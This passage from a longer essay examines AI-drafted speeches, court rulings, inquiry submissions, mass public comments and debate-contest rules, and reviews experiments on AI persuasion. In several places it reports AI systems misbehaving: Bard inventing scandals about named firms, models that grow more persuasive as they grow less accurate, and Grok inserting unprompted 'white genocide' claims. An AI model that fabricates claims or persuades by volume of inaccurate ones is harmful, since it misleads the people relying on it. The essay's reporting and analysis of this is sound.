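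The exemption lapses if someone uses AI to change the substance of a text after the last human sign-off. Suppose the aide on the train had worked for a prime minister in the EU, and Burnham's counterpart had already approved the draft. If ChatGPT's more emotive version had then gone straight onto the government's website, it would have needed a label despite the earlier approval, unless somebody reviewed it again.

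It is less clear how the rules apply to a speech that parliament itself publishes. The Commission does not treat those who only pass on other people's content as deployers, so a parliament publishing its official record is presumably not one. The member who used the chatbot is a deployer but did not publish the transcript. The guidelines ask deployers in a chain of publication to take proportionate steps so that a label reaches the eventual reader, so a member might have to tell the official reporters about the chatbot, though few seem likely to do so.

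The weakness of the exemption is that outsiders cannot see whether the review took place. If a ministry publishes an unlabelled speech on its website, a person may have written it, an AI system may have written it and an official checked it, or the ministry may have broken the law. Anyone may complain to the national authority, which can ask for evidence of the review. Fines can reach €15 million, or 3% of worldwide turnover for companies if that is higher. The maximum for EU institutions is €750,000. It is unclear whether an authority would investigate a minister over a speech. For members of parliament, it would also have to consider the legal protection that many countries give to parliamentary business.

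Those who do need a label can use an optional EU icon from the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, published in June 2026. According to the code, it is voluntary and adds no duties to the Act.

### Judges who sign what AI drafted

A judge who signs a ruling adopts its words as fully as a lawyer who signs a brief, and the judge's words have greater effect because the parties must obey them. In the summer of 2025, two federal trial judges, Julien Xavier Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew rulings after litigants pointed out errors in them (ABA Journal, *2 federal judges reveal AI use by staff members*). Both said the errors had not affected the overall result but declined to say much about how the errors had happened (The Washington Times, 2025).

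In October Charles Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, questioned the judges about their use of AI. His questions, which the committee published, included whether the judges, their clerks or other court staff had used generative AI, and whether anyone had entered non-public information about a case into it. Grassley argued that judges should meet a higher standard than the lawyers who appear before them, because judges' rulings bind people.

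Both judges then admitted that staff had used AI. Wingate wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity to synthesise information. Neals wrote that a law school intern had used AI, and that a draft decision in a securities case "was released in error — human error" (Reuters, 2025). Neither ruling had gone through the usual review in the judge's office, and both judges said they had since improved it.

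"Human error" is a fair description, since the AI's mistakes became part of a court ruling only because nobody caught them first. But judges have been less generous to lawyers who offered the same explanation, and the lawyer in *Fletcher* probably paid more for not being forthcoming. Neals and Wingate were not very forthcoming either until a senator wrote to them. Rule 11 does not apply to judges. A party who finds an invented quotation in a ruling can ask the judge to correct it, appeal or file a complaint about the judge's conduct, but cannot ask for the judge to pay the legal costs.

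Neals responded by banning his staff from using AI for research and drafting. Bloomberg Government's *Judges’ AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025) reports that this dismayed people who want courts to embrace the technology. The ban also seems a weak remedy because, by Neals's account, the intern's law school already strictly prohibited the use of AI in internships, and the intern used it anyway. A rule that somebody must look up every citation before a draft leaves the office would have stopped the ruling whether or not the intern admitted using AI.

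Courts have begun to set rules for their own use of AI, mostly about care rather than disclosure. In a letter to Grassley, the Administrative Office of the United States Courts (2025) described how the federal judiciary was evaluating AI. Interim guidance that the office had circulated that July warns against handing decisions to AI, recommends that users check everything it produces, and reminds judges that they are accountable for the result. Guidance for judges in England and Wales says they generally need not describe the research or preparation behind a judgment. Canada's Federal Court went further in 2023, when it began requiring litigants to declare their use of AI and promised not to use AI to make its own judgments and orders without first consulting the public.

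### Does a court that demands disclosure owe it?

Judge Wang requires a certificate about AI with every filing in her court, but her order does not cover her own rulings. This looks unfair, and litigants might reasonably ask why they must disclose how they wrote a two-page motion when the court need not disclose how it wrote the decision.

One argument against requiring judges to disclose AI use is that law clerks have drafted judges' opinions for generations, and courts do not announce which ones. Rulings are also read more closely than most writing because the losing side has every reason to check them line by line. Litigants found the errors in the New Jersey and Mississippi rulings within weeks. Disclosure rules for lawyers are meant to help busy judges decide what to check, and the losing party hardly needs that help.

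This is convincing for citations and wording, but a judge also has to read the evidence, weigh it and decide. Suppose a clerk gives an AI system 2,000 pages of testimony, and the judge reads only its four-page summary. If the summary leaves out one witness who supported the tenant, the ruling may cite real cases, quote accurately and still be wrong, and nobody could find the reason by reading it. The tenant's lawyer would see only that the judge did not mention the witness, and judges often leave witnesses out for good reasons.

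So a court owes disclosure at least when the judge has relied on an AI's account of the evidence or arguments. If AI only helped with drafting, it should be enough for the judge to check and sign the ruling, which is also all that New York's state courts ask of lawyers. A judge who demands more from lawyers, as Wang does, has a harder time explaining why her own rulings should not carry a similar certificate. The certificate would take one sentence, and requiring it would have made Neals and Wingate ask their staff about AI use before issuing their rulings.

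If judges disclosed their use of AI, losing litigants would cite every disclosure in their appeals, and higher courts would have to spend time on complaints about tools that made no difference. But appeal courts already deal with complaints that a judge copied one side's draft order, and they can handle these the same way, by asking whether the judge actually decided the case.

### Evidence from people who are real but did not check

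Most people who send evidence to a parliamentary inquiry do so voluntarily, and the committee has little power over those who are careless. In 2023 a group of accounting academics sent an Australian Senate inquiry into consulting firms a submission that relied partly on Google's chatbot Bard, which had invented scandals involving large firms. The submission accused KPMG, for example, of auditing the Commonwealth Bank during a financial planning scandal, when KPMG had never audited the bank. Deloitte complained to the Senate about false claims against it. James Guthrie, the professor who had used Bard, took responsibility and apologised.

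The academics met the duty of adoption because they signed their names, had expertise and owned up, but they broke the duty to check. A line at the top reading "prepared with the help of AI" might have made a Senate official suspicious, but the accusations would still have been false. The warning would have helped only if the academics had known that the accusations needed checking.

False evidence to a parliament can do more harm than a false citation in court. The law protects submissions to an inquiry from defamation claims, so the firms could not sue over the academics' false accusations. An inquiry also has no opposing lawyers to look for mistakes, so the firms had to find the accusations themselves and write to the inquiry.

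Existing rules on evidence were not designed for chatbots. Committees at Westminster have long asked that written evidence be original work rather than something already published. The rule was meant to stop organisations from sending in old reports, and a chatbot's fabrication easily meets that requirement, since it has never been published. It would be more useful to ask for sources to support any factual claim about a named person or company. This would burden few people, because most submissions accuse nobody, and an official could check a handful of links in an afternoon.

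### Comments in bulk

The other problem with public submissions is their number. In June 2025 the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution in and around Los Angeles, voted 7 to 5 against rules to move buyers away from gas furnaces and water heaters. The Los Angeles Times later reported that more than 20,000 opposing comments had arrived through CiviClick, which sells AI-powered software for advocacy campaigns. When the district's staff contacted a small sample of the supposed authors, at least three said they had not written to it.

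Nobody can say whether the comments changed the result. Two changed votes would have reversed it, but board members also hear from companies, unions and local politicians. The number of false comments among the 20,000 can't be estimated from three denials without knowing how many people the staff contacted and how many replied.

A larger check would not be difficult. If a regulator wrote to 300 commenters chosen at random and all of them confirmed their comments, probably no more than about 1% of the comments, or 200 out of 20,000, would be forged. But many people would not reply, and replies would be least likely where someone had borrowed or invented the name. The regulator would therefore have to treat silence as a sign of possible forgery, although many honest people ignore emails from regulators.

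People forged public comments before chatbots existed. The New York attorney general found that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments sent to the US telecommunications regulator about internet rules in 2017 were fake. Many repeated the same few sentences, which made the fraud easier to spot. A language model can now give each of 20,000 comments different wording, concerns and spelling mistakes.

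AI is only part of what went wrong in such a campaign. A tenant who speaks little English might ask a chatbot to write to the air regulator about her old gas heater, read a translation, correct the heater's age and send the letter under her own name. Most of the wording came from the AI system, but she can answer questions about the heater, and the regulator has learned something it could not have found elsewhere. If a campaign sends a letter with the same wording in the name of a man in Pasadena who has never heard of it, no one has seen the heater it describes, and no one will reply if an official writes back.

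A disclosure rule treats the two letters alike, and in practice it would do worse, since the tenant might label her letter while the campaign would not. Emailing each person a link to confirm their comment would distinguish the letters much better. Confirming would take the tenant a few seconds, and the check would stop anyone from submitting a comment under a man's name and real email address unless they controlled that address. Campaigns could still create false addresses. A regulator should also offer another route to people without email.

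Regulators could reasonably accept anonymous arguments from anyone, including a chatbot, and confirm that a real person is behind a comment only when it gives a personal account or is counted in a tally of residents. As with speeches, a real person matters most when officials cannot test a claim themselves, such as a description of someone's own home. A count of how many residents object is also of little use unless those residents are real.

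Some emails to MPs come from real people who click a button on a campaign's website and let its software write the message. They agree with the cause but may not have read the text. Davey, who worked in a British MP's office for 18 months, says these emails took less than a minute to send and hours to answer. She cites a survey in which MPs' staff estimated that they receive twice as many emails as a year earlier, and 64% were struggling to meet the demands of the job, up from less than half. One member of staff had the impression that half of the emails contained AI text.

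Davey also cites a poll in which almost half of respondents did not support MPs using AI in any capacity. She thinks voters will have to compromise, and suggests that if they don't want AI to draft speeches, they should accept it in replies to mass campaigns. People who clicked a button to send a campaign email would lose little, since they didn't write the original either. But the compromise is a bad one for a constituent who has used a chatbot to explain a complicated problem with her benefits, because her email may look just as artificial and be handled the same way. An office could tell the two apart by asking each sender what has happened to them personally, which campaign senders would usually leave blank.

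## Originality rules in debate and speech contests

Debate and speech contests compare people, so judges treat a speech as evidence of the contestant's own skill at arguing. It is poor evidence if a chatbot wrote it. By contrast, an official who reads a tenant's letter wants to know about her heater, and it hardly matters how well she writes.

In a contest that requires original work, undisclosed AI text is deceptive even if nothing in it is false. A pupil who recites a chatbot's speech about empty homes misleads the judges even if she has checked every fact and agrees with every sentence, because by entering she told them that the speech was her own work. Disclosure would make her honest, but the judges would then have only her delivery to score.

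Letting everyone use AI would be fairer, but it would change what the contest measures. Suppose, with invented scores, that judges average their marks for writing and delivery. Anna gets 70 for writing and 80 for delivery, an average of 75, and loses to Ben, who gets 85 and 75, an average of 80. If Anna alone uses a chatbot whose scripts earn 90, she wins by 85 to 80. If both use it, she still wins, by 85 to 82.5, because their scripts are equally good and her delivery is better.

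Organisers also have to decide which skills they want to compare. In a moot court, law students argue an invented case before judges. The Manfred Lachs Space Law Moot Court Competition's *Policy on the Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025) lists language improvement as one way AI can help students, and says good English is crucial for the competition. A student who argues in her third language could reasonably say that a chatbot's corrections let the judges see her legal ability more clearly.

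### School debate in the United States

The National Speech & Debate Association, the largest organisation for school debate in the United States, has strict rules on AI for prepared speeches and much looser ones for debates. Its *High School Unified Manual* (2026) describes Original Oratory as a memorised persuasive speech of up to ten minutes that the contestant composed. At most 150 words may be quotation, and the student and the coach must both sign a statement that the speech is the student's original work.

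The National Speech & Debate Association prohibited students in such events at its 2026 national tournament from "quoting or paraphrasing text directly from generative AI sources". They could use AI to find articles, ideas and sources, but had to produce the original source of any evidence on request. A student speaking about AI could quote a chatbot as an illustration, within the usual limit on quotations.

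In debate events, students also may not cite AI as a source and must be able to produce the original source. But the AI rule for debates omits the ban on quoting or paraphrasing AI text, and the debate rules do not seem to require debaters to write their own cases. Debaters have long used other people's research, including published handbooks, and they answer for its accuracy "even if they have acquired the evidence other than by original research". Here the association relies more on verification and adoption than on originality, and it does not require debaters to tell the judge that AI helped them.

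The rules for the round itself are harder to interpret. Debaters at the national tournament may use the internet to research arguments, but they may not receive help from "non-competitors", and the penalty is disqualification. The examples of non-competitors are all people, such as coaches and other students. However, the examples of forbidden help include "other information not generated by the participating competitors in your round", which could describe a chatbot's advice. Read literally, that phrase would also forbid using web pages, which the rules allow, so it must have a narrower meaning.

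In November 2024 the association's rules committee considered banning AI in extemporaneous speaking, in which students prepare a speech at short notice, but doubted that a ban was practical (National Speech & Debate Association, *2024 November Competition Rules Minutes*, 2024). A year later a member proposed banning AI in debates and in Congressional Debate, a mock legislature. The committee kept the existing rules because it thought a ban would be hard to enforce and wanted to teach students to use AI ethically (National Speech & Debate Association, *Competition and Rules Leadership Committee November Meeting Minutes*, 2025). In May 2026 the board agreed to set up a working group on AI (National Speech & Debate Association, *Board of Directors Spring Minutes*, 2026).

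In Congressional Debate, students may not use the internet to get help from "any person" if the speech would then no longer be their original work. The rule therefore bars a student's brother from texting her a speech, but it does not clearly bar her from using a chatbot to write one.

There are two main ways to complain. A debater who thinks an opponent's evidence does not exist can make a formal allegation, and the judge stops the round to examine it. If the allegation is right, the opponent loses the round and normally faces disqualification; otherwise, the accuser loses the round. For other breaches at the national tournament, a coach or another authorised adult files a protest, and a Rules Protest Panel decides it. Debaters who use electronic devices in a round consent to a search of the relevant files after a protest, and the protest succeeds if they refuse. Officials may therefore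 be able to read a debater's chat with an AI tool, which is much better evidence than an AI detector's score.

### Public speaking clubs

Toastmasters International is a worldwide organisation of public speaking clubs. Its *Speech Contest Rulebook* (2025), which covers July 2026 to June 2027, has general rules on borrowed material but does not appear to mention AI. The organisation's *Speech Contest Rulebook Explanation of Changes* contains no new rule on AI either.

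Contestants must create their own speeches, and each speech must be "substantially original". They may devote at most 25% of it to quoting, paraphrasing or referring to "another person's content", and must identify that content while they speak. In a seven-minute speech at about 130 words a minute, 25% is about 230 words. Before the contest, each contestant certifies in writing to the chief judge that the content is substantially original.

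A chatbot is not a person, so it is unclear whether AI text counts toward the 25% limit. A contestant could argue that it does not, but she would still have to explain how she had created her own speech. It would be more sensible to treat the chatbot like any other author. She could then use up to 230 of its words if she identified them to the audience.

The organisation's magazine gives looser advice for speeches in general. In *Do’s and Don’ts of Using AI in Speechwriting*, Tobenkin (2026) says that AI should not write the speech. Two experienced members, including president-elect Stefano McGhee, think speakers need not tell the audience about AI help with brainstorming or preparation, but should disclose it if AI wrote some of the speech. McGhee has also uploaded past speeches to teach the tool his style, and has asked it for openings and endings. A contestant who did the same could probably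 sign the certificate honestly if she wrote the sentences herself, though some other contestants might disagree.

During the contest, the format limits AI use more than any rule does. In the Table Topics contest, speakers wait outside until the previous speaker has finished, hear their topic when the chair introduces them, and talk for one to two minutes.

Only contestants and voting judges may protest about originality, and they must do so before the contest ends. The speaker has a right to respond, and a majority of the voting judges must agree to disqualify. This process is quick and fair to the accused, but the judges have little to go on beyond the speech and the speaker's reply. A rival who learns after the contest that the speaker used a chatbot can no longer protest.

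### Model United Nations

In a model United Nations, students represent countries and negotiate resolutions. The 2026 policy of the Secondary Schools United Nations Symposium (SSUNS) is the strictest of the three. Before the conference, delegates may use AI to do background research, explain difficult concepts and brainstorm about policy. They may not use it to write any part of a position paper, which sets out a country's views, or to produce clauses, draft resolutions or speeches. During the conference they may not use AI tools at all. The policy does not list disclosure among its conditions for using AI beforehand.

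Model United Nations delegates have no single opponent with an obvious motive to protest, so enforcement of originality rules depends mostly on the staff who read the papers. At National Model United Nations, a conference for college students, organisers refuse to review plagiarised papers and may report serious cases to faculty advisers, according to NMUN's *Prepare for Committee*.

The plagiarism policy of another conference, American Model United Nations (AMUN, 2025), applies even to delegates who copy existing texts while following their country's real policy. This is slightly unrealistic, since real ambassadors often read out what their foreign ministry has drafted. But the conference also aims to teach, and students learn little diplomacy by copying a ministry's text.

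### One debater, three uses of AI

Suppose a student has to argue that councils should be allowed to take over empty homes. A week before the contest, she asks a chatbot for evidence and reads the study of vacant housing it suggests. She then has it write her four-minute opening case. During her preparation time in the round, she types in her opponent's point about compensation for owners, and the chatbot suggests a reply.

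| Use of AI | Debate event, National Speech & Debate Association | Contest speech, Toastmasters International | Conference, SSUNS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the study | Allowed, if she can produce the study | Allowed, if she identifies the study in her speech | Allowed as background research |
| Writes the opening case | Apparently allowed; forbidden if she delivers it as an Original Oratory | Forbidden, because contestants must create their own speeches | Forbidden |
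| Suggests the rebuttal | Probably allowed at the national tournament | No direct equivalent; the speech must still be substantially original | Forbidden |

Using a chatbot to find evidence causes the least trouble, because a contestant can read the study before she relies on it. If the chatbot invented the study and she didn't check, a debate opponent could ask to see it, and she would face disqualification.

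The rebuttal matters most for a fair comparison because it shows how well a debater thinks when she cannot know what is coming. If her coach had texted her the reply she got from the chatbot, she would have been disqualified. The judge has just as much reason to object to the chatbot, because in both cases she didn't work out the reply herself. The committee's worry about enforcement is not very convincing. A coach's message is about as hard to spot as a chatbot's, yet the association bans messages from coaches and lets officials search devices.

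Some organisers prevent contestants from using AI during rounds. Iowa's high school speech association adopted the national wording in 2023 and added a ban on generative AI during competition, with possible disqualification (IHSSA's *Use of AI Policy* (2023)). The National Speech & Debate Association lets districts that hold qualifying tournaments in person keep older rules that ban internet access during rounds, so a student might have to qualify without a chatbot but be free to consult one at the finals. The Ronald Reagan Presidential Foundation and Institute's *Participant Debate Guide* bans laptops and tablets during rounds, which has much the same effect, though it doesn't mention AI.

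The American middle-school debate coach fitzyhistory describes another method in *AI Can Prep Your Case. It Can't Save You at the Lectern*. Pupils get the topics about a month in advance and may prepare as they like, but they don't learn which motion and side they will argue until 20 minutes before the round. They can still bring chatbot-written cases for every side, but they will have to know them all well.

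### Disputes in 2025 and 2026

There appears to be no public record of a disqualification for AI use in a speech or debate contest in 2025 or 2026. Some disqualifications may have gone unreported, because organisers have little reason to publish rulings against teenagers.

There have been disputes about what the rules allow. According to the petition *Ban the Use of AI in Speech and Debate Rounds*, a team of beginners was told its opponents could use AI as much as they wanted during a round, because no national rule prohibited it. That is only the petitioners' account, but it fits the most likely reading of the rule. In an earlier blog post, *ChatGPT Is This Real*, a student explains that they did not report someone they suspected of using AI in extemporaneous speaking because the 2023–24 rules seemed to allow it.

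The protests that the rules committee discussed in November 2025 were about people's conduct, not AI use. Several alleged that spectators at the national tournament had messaged debaters by laptop or phone, and the committee recommended limiting spectators' use of technology.

One tournament in Stoa, a league for homeschooled students, planned to check scripts with an AI detector. Under Stoa Hub's *AI Policy & Due Process*, the director convenes an adjudication team if the software rates a script as more than 10% AI-generated. Having people decide is wise because detectors sometimes flag human writing, but a student who wrote every word may struggle to prove it unless she has kept her drafts.

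### What legislatures and courts can borrow

A contest is meant to reveal differences in skill, and a chatbot's help spoils the comparison. Voters, however, need parliament to make sound decisions, and litigants need the court to reach the right result. If a chatbot gives a member a better argument about compensation for owners, the House is better informed. In court, unequal skill is a source of injustice, which a chatbot may reduce for a tenant without a lawyer. The main reason for originality rules in contests is therefore a poor reason to ban AI text in legislatures and courts.

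The reasoning behind contest originality rules applies better where the public is judging a person. Voters watching two candidates debate are partly comparing how well they think under pressure, so a candidate who received replies from a chatbot through an earpiece would deceive them much as a school debater doing the same would deceive a judge. A minister who reads out an AI-written account of a bill deceives voters less, because few of them treat that speech as a test of the minister's talent.

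The evidence rules in Congressional Debate would be more useful to a real parliament. After a speech, a student may formally ask for the source of a claim, and the speaker must produce it within the next two speeches while the debate continues. A parliament could adopt this with little change. The chair would only have to decide whether the member had produced a source, not whether a statistic was true or whether AI had supplied it. Members who had read out a figure invented by a chatbot would have to correct it the same day.

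The contests' methods of investigation would work badly in parliaments and courts. Searching an MP's phone could expose constituents' private letters, and allowing such searches would give the majority party a way to attack its opponents. It would also be a mistake for courts to make lawyers lose a case when their accusations fail, because lawyers might then stop reporting citations that look false.

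## Whether AI-written persuasion harms deliberation

Legislatures and courts, unlike debating contests, exist to reach good decisions, so hidden AI drafting harms them if it makes the exchange of reasons worse. Speakers may offer reasons they do not hold, and the text may persuade listeners who should have resisted it. Using the drafting tool may change the speaker's views, or both sides may make the same points at greater length. Each of these worries has been used to argue for disclosure.

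### What deliberation is supposed to do

Deliberation is discussion in which people decide what to do by giving one another reasons. The best-known account of it is in *Moral Consciousness and Communicative Action* (1983), by the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. He thought a discussion justifies its result only if the better argument wins, without threats or trickery. Borrowing from the legal theorist Robert Alexy, he listed rules that people take for granted whenever they argue seriously. Under these rules, anyone able to speak may take part, make or question any claim, and express wishes and needs, and nobody may stop them by coercion. Speakers may assert only what they believe.

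Parliaments routinely break these rules with time limits and party whips, but Habermas meant the rules as a standard for judging real discussions. By that standard, AI drafting does harm if it leads people to assert what they do not believe, and good if it lets people take part who previously could not.

In *The Trouble with Being Earnest* (2006), the political theorist Elizabeth Markovits argued against the rule that speakers should believe what they say. She objected that nobody can see whether a speaker is sincere, and that an audience looking for sincerity starts judging the speaker's character and neglects what she said. Taken to its conclusion, this objection means that only the reasons matter, so a sound case for letting councils take over empty homes is just as sound from a paid lobbyist or a chatbot. Researchers who score parliamentary debates mostly work this way. The Discourse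 Quality Index, which Marco Steenbergen and colleagues published in 2003, rates how well speakers justify their demands and how much respect they show, but leaves out sincerity because scorers cannot observe it.

### Sincerity

When the member in the housing debate says that her town should not waste the flats above its shops, listeners assume that this is why she supports the bill. If it is her real reason, a good answer may change her vote, and an amendment that deals with it may win her over. If a chatbot came up with the reason and she only read it out, opponents who answer it are wasting their time. On this argument, she should tell them where it came from.

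The usual reply is that barristers, school debaters and MPs reading a script from the whips argue for positions they may not hold, that nobody is deceived because everyone knows this, and that a chatbot adds nothing new.

That reply works well for courts, where the judge decides and the advocates do not need open minds. In a legislature, speakers also vote, so it matters whether the reasons they give are their real ones. It matters less under party discipline, because members often vote as they do because their party tells them to, and their opponents know it. The sincerity argument is therefore strongest in free votes, in committees that work across party lines and in small councils, where members can still change their minds.

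Some evidence suggests that groups benefit from real conviction. In *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (2001), Charlan Nemeth, Keith Brown and John Rogers report that groups with a genuine dissenter came up with more and better solutions than groups in which someone had the job of playing devil's advocate. John Stuart Mill had made a similar claim in *On Liberty* (1859), where he wrote that people should hear opposing arguments "from persons who actually believe them", because he feared that anyone else would put the case feebly. Chatbots do not argue feebly, which partly answers Mill's concern but not the 2001 finding, since the devil's advocates in that study were trying to play the part well.

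The evidence does not support a duty to label every AI draft, because a member can believe every word a chatbot wrote for her. But some insincere statements deceive people whatever the convention. A chatbot asked for a moving speech may write that the speaker has lain awake thinking about homeless families. If she reads this out and it isn't true, she has told the House something false about herself. This would be just as wrong if an aide had written the line, and disclosing who drafted it would not make it true.

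### Persuasive power

Another argument for disclosure is based on experiments in which AI systems change people's minds more than humans do, partly by making false claims. On this view, if audiences cannot spot those claims, they should at least know when AI wrote the text, so that they can be more careful.

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, had 820 people debate online against another person or GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. Some opponents received personal information about the people they were debating. When GPT-4 had this information, participants had 81.7% higher odds of moving towards its view than towards a human opponent's. If 50 in 100 people would have moved towards a human, roughly 65 would have moved towards GPT-4. Without the information, GPT-4's lead was smaller and could have been due to chance.

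A much larger set of experiments, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), led by Kobi Hackenburg, had nearly 77,000 people talk to 19 models about political issues. Training and prompting affected the models' persuasiveness more than personal information did. The researchers assigned prompts at random and found that the prompts that led models to make more claims also made them more persuasive. The training and prompts that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

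In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) analysed 18,978 text conversations to compare AI systems with skilled human persuaders. In the attitude experiments, members of the public rated a British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes with a human or an AI persuader, without being told which, and rated it again. The human persuaders could win up to £1,000.

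| Human persuaders | Preparation | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 random members of the public | None | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | The issues, a week ahead | 5.9 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | About 3 hours of conversations in the tournament | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters, including 4 world champions | About 8 hours of paid research and 5 practice conversations | 4.6 |
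| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | Another 8 hours, with a tool that showed them what the AI would have said | 4.1 |
| The same coached debaters, against an AI limited to human speed and length | As above | 0.0 |

The last row is the most useful for judging a speech. The unrestricted AI answered in under a second with about 294 words, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made the AI wait as long and write as little as the debaters, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

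Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI normally wins because it gives so much information. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation when unrestricted and about 12 when restricted. Across all the human and AI groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Quantity cannot be the whole explanation, because by the paper's figures the coached debaters made fewer than five claims per conversation and were still as persuasive as the restricted AI.

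Listeners were bad at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were wrong was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with whether listeners felt that the persuader had lied or made things up. Some models were more accurate than the human persuaders, and others were much less accurate.

When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's persuasive effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. This decline may matter little for parliaments, which usually vote within days of a debate.

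### From a chat window to a chamber

None of these experiments tested a text that a person reads aloud to trained opponents. The AI persuaders adapted to each reply, which a printed speech cannot do. The participants were paid volunteers with no one on hand to contradict the AI, whereas a minister who hears a doubtful figure has officials to check it and a chance to reply. The AI's lead was also somewhat smaller among people who knew more about the issue, at 5.4 points against 7.0, and members who attend a debate on a bill tend to know something about its subject.

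A three-minute speech contains about 400 words whoever drafted it, so reading aloud removes the AI's speed advantage, which mattered most in the experiments. But most members are not coached debating champions. The restricted AI moved listeners by nearly 10 points, about twice as far as random members of the public did. An AI draft could therefore make an average speaker noticeably more persuasive even at the pace of speech, though this compares two separate experiments.

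Changing a member's opinion might not change her vote. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that AI persuasion had sizeable effects on political behaviour, such as signing petitions. However, its effects on opinions did not match its effects on actions, and the information-heavy style that works best on opinions was less effective at producing action. Members also answer to party whips, so they may vote against their own opinions.

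There is little evidence about expert audiences, and there seems to be no published experiment in which judges compared AI-written briefs with human ones. The closest study is *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* (Salinas, Frieders and colleagues, 2026). Sixteen American contract law professors answered questions of the kind students ask in office hours, then compared pairs of anonymous answers, some of them written by an AI. They preferred the AI's answer to a colleague's about 75% of the time. They flagged 12% of the professors' answers as likely to mislead a student, compared with 3.5% of the AI's. Longer answers won more often, but length and style explained only part of the AI's lead. However, the professors were choosing the answer they would rather give a student, and an argument that suits a student may not hold up when an opposing lawyer challenges it.

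Appellate lawyers disagree about how good AI is at legal advocacy. In *Are AI-generated briefs persuasive?*, Myron Moskovitz (2026) grants that AI briefs are well researched and logically organised, but thinks experienced lawyers are better at strategy and at the human side of judging. He makes his living from appeals, so he has an interest in that answer. Adam Unikowsky, who is also an appellate lawyer, reached the opposite view. He gave Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4 the briefs from a Supreme Court case he had argued, had it answer the justices' actual questions, and concluded that an AI lawyer would be an above-average advocate there. Ho and Martin (2026) note in *An AI Playground for the Courts* that the model sometimes missed the point of a question and that the audio took a lot of editing. The model dates from 2025, and newer ones would probably do better. Complaints flagged as AI-written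 have been found to succeed in American courts as often as others, which is a reason to doubt that AI text is especially persuasive to judges.

The experiments justify worrying about false claims that sound informative, but they suggest fact-checking as the remedy. A label for AI authorship would also flag accurate AI speeches and would miss inaccurate human ones. It may not even make listeners more skeptical, since earlier research found that AI labels did not make messages less persuasive.

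### Influence on the speaker

AI drafting may also affect deliberation before the speech begins, by changing what the speaker thinks. If a member unknowingly takes her opinion from a drafting tool, she is partly representing the tool's output instead of her constituents.

*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), by Maurice Jakesch and others, reports an experiment in which about 1,500 people wrote a post on whether social media is good for society. Some of them had a writing assistant set up to suggest text on one side. Their posts leaned towards the assistant's side, and so did their answers to a survey afterwards. People whose assistant criticised social media were more likely to say that it was bad for society. The effect was small, at 0.19 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary), but it came from writing one short post. In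 later experiments, Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and others found the same shift in opinion on other social issues, and warning people about the assistant's bias did not prevent it.

A field experiment suggests that ordinary chatbot use has much less influence. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters from three American states to use it. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each user's view on universal basic income, a regular state payment to everybody, whenever the conversation offered a natural opening. This group's views moved by 0.034 standard deviations, or about one percentage point in a hypothetical ballot. Another group had a single conversation in which the chatbot openly argued against their view, and they moved by 0.36 standard deviations,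 or 21 percentage points.

The hidden persuasion had so little effect mainly because the subject rarely came up. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the site, 40% of the users in the hidden-persuasion group never had a conversation that mentioned basic income. A member drafting a speech has already raised the subject, so her position is closer to that of people in a side experiment, whom Velez and colleagues instructed and paid to discuss social media with a chatbot that presented it favourably. Their views shifted by 0.168 standard deviations, about five times the eight-week effect, and most of the shift remained three weeks later.

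Drafting with AI also changes what speakers learn from preparing a speech. ABA Journal's *Mind Your Business* argues that lawyers discover their arguments by struggling to put them into words, and cites research by Linda Flower and John Hayes showing that writers generate and revise ideas as they write. In the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, Daniel Schwarcz, a law professor who has tested AI in legal work, describes large gains in efficiency and growing gains in quality, but thinks the biggest risk is "cognitive decline". A member who only edits AI drafts may get better speeches but understand less of what she votes on.

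A reasonable reply is that aides, lobbyists and party briefings influence members too, usually on purpose. Unlike the assistants in these experiments, a chatbot also generally argues for whatever its user asks. This reply works well for a member who starts with a firm view, but less well for a backbencher who has to speak tomorrow on a bill she has never read, because she will probably ask the chatbot what the issues are before she asks it for a speech.

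Disclosing AI use to the audience does little to protect the speaker from the chatbot's influence, which she often doesn't notice. She would do better to write down her own view and main reasons before opening the chatbot. Disclosure could still help outsiders if it named the system. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. Users noticed because the claims were out of place. A subtler slant on pensions or planning law could spread through a hundred speeches, and journalists could trace it only if they knew which members had used the same model.

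### Sameness and volume

That risk is greater because so few companies supply the models. Both sides of a debate may use the same chatbot, and its maker decides which positions it will argue for and how well. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that this gives these companies influence even if every side has equal access.

The best-known evidence on loss of variety comes from fiction. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (2024), Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser gave some writers of very short stories ideas from GPT-4. Readers found these stories more creative, especially when the writers were otherwise less creative, but the stories were also more alike than those written without help. Nobody seems to have measured whether AI has made arguments in parliaments more alike.

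Relying on the same AI summary could make a committee worse at catching misreadings even if each member made fewer of them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five members each read a clause for themselves, and each has a one-in-five chance of misreading it, independently of the others. All five misread about one clause in 3,000 (0.2⁵ = 0.00032), so there is nearly always somebody to object. Now suppose that all five rely on one chatbot's summary, which is wrong about only one clause in twenty. Each member is wrong a quarter as often as before, but all five are now wrong together on one clause in twenty, so nobody objects about 150 times as often.

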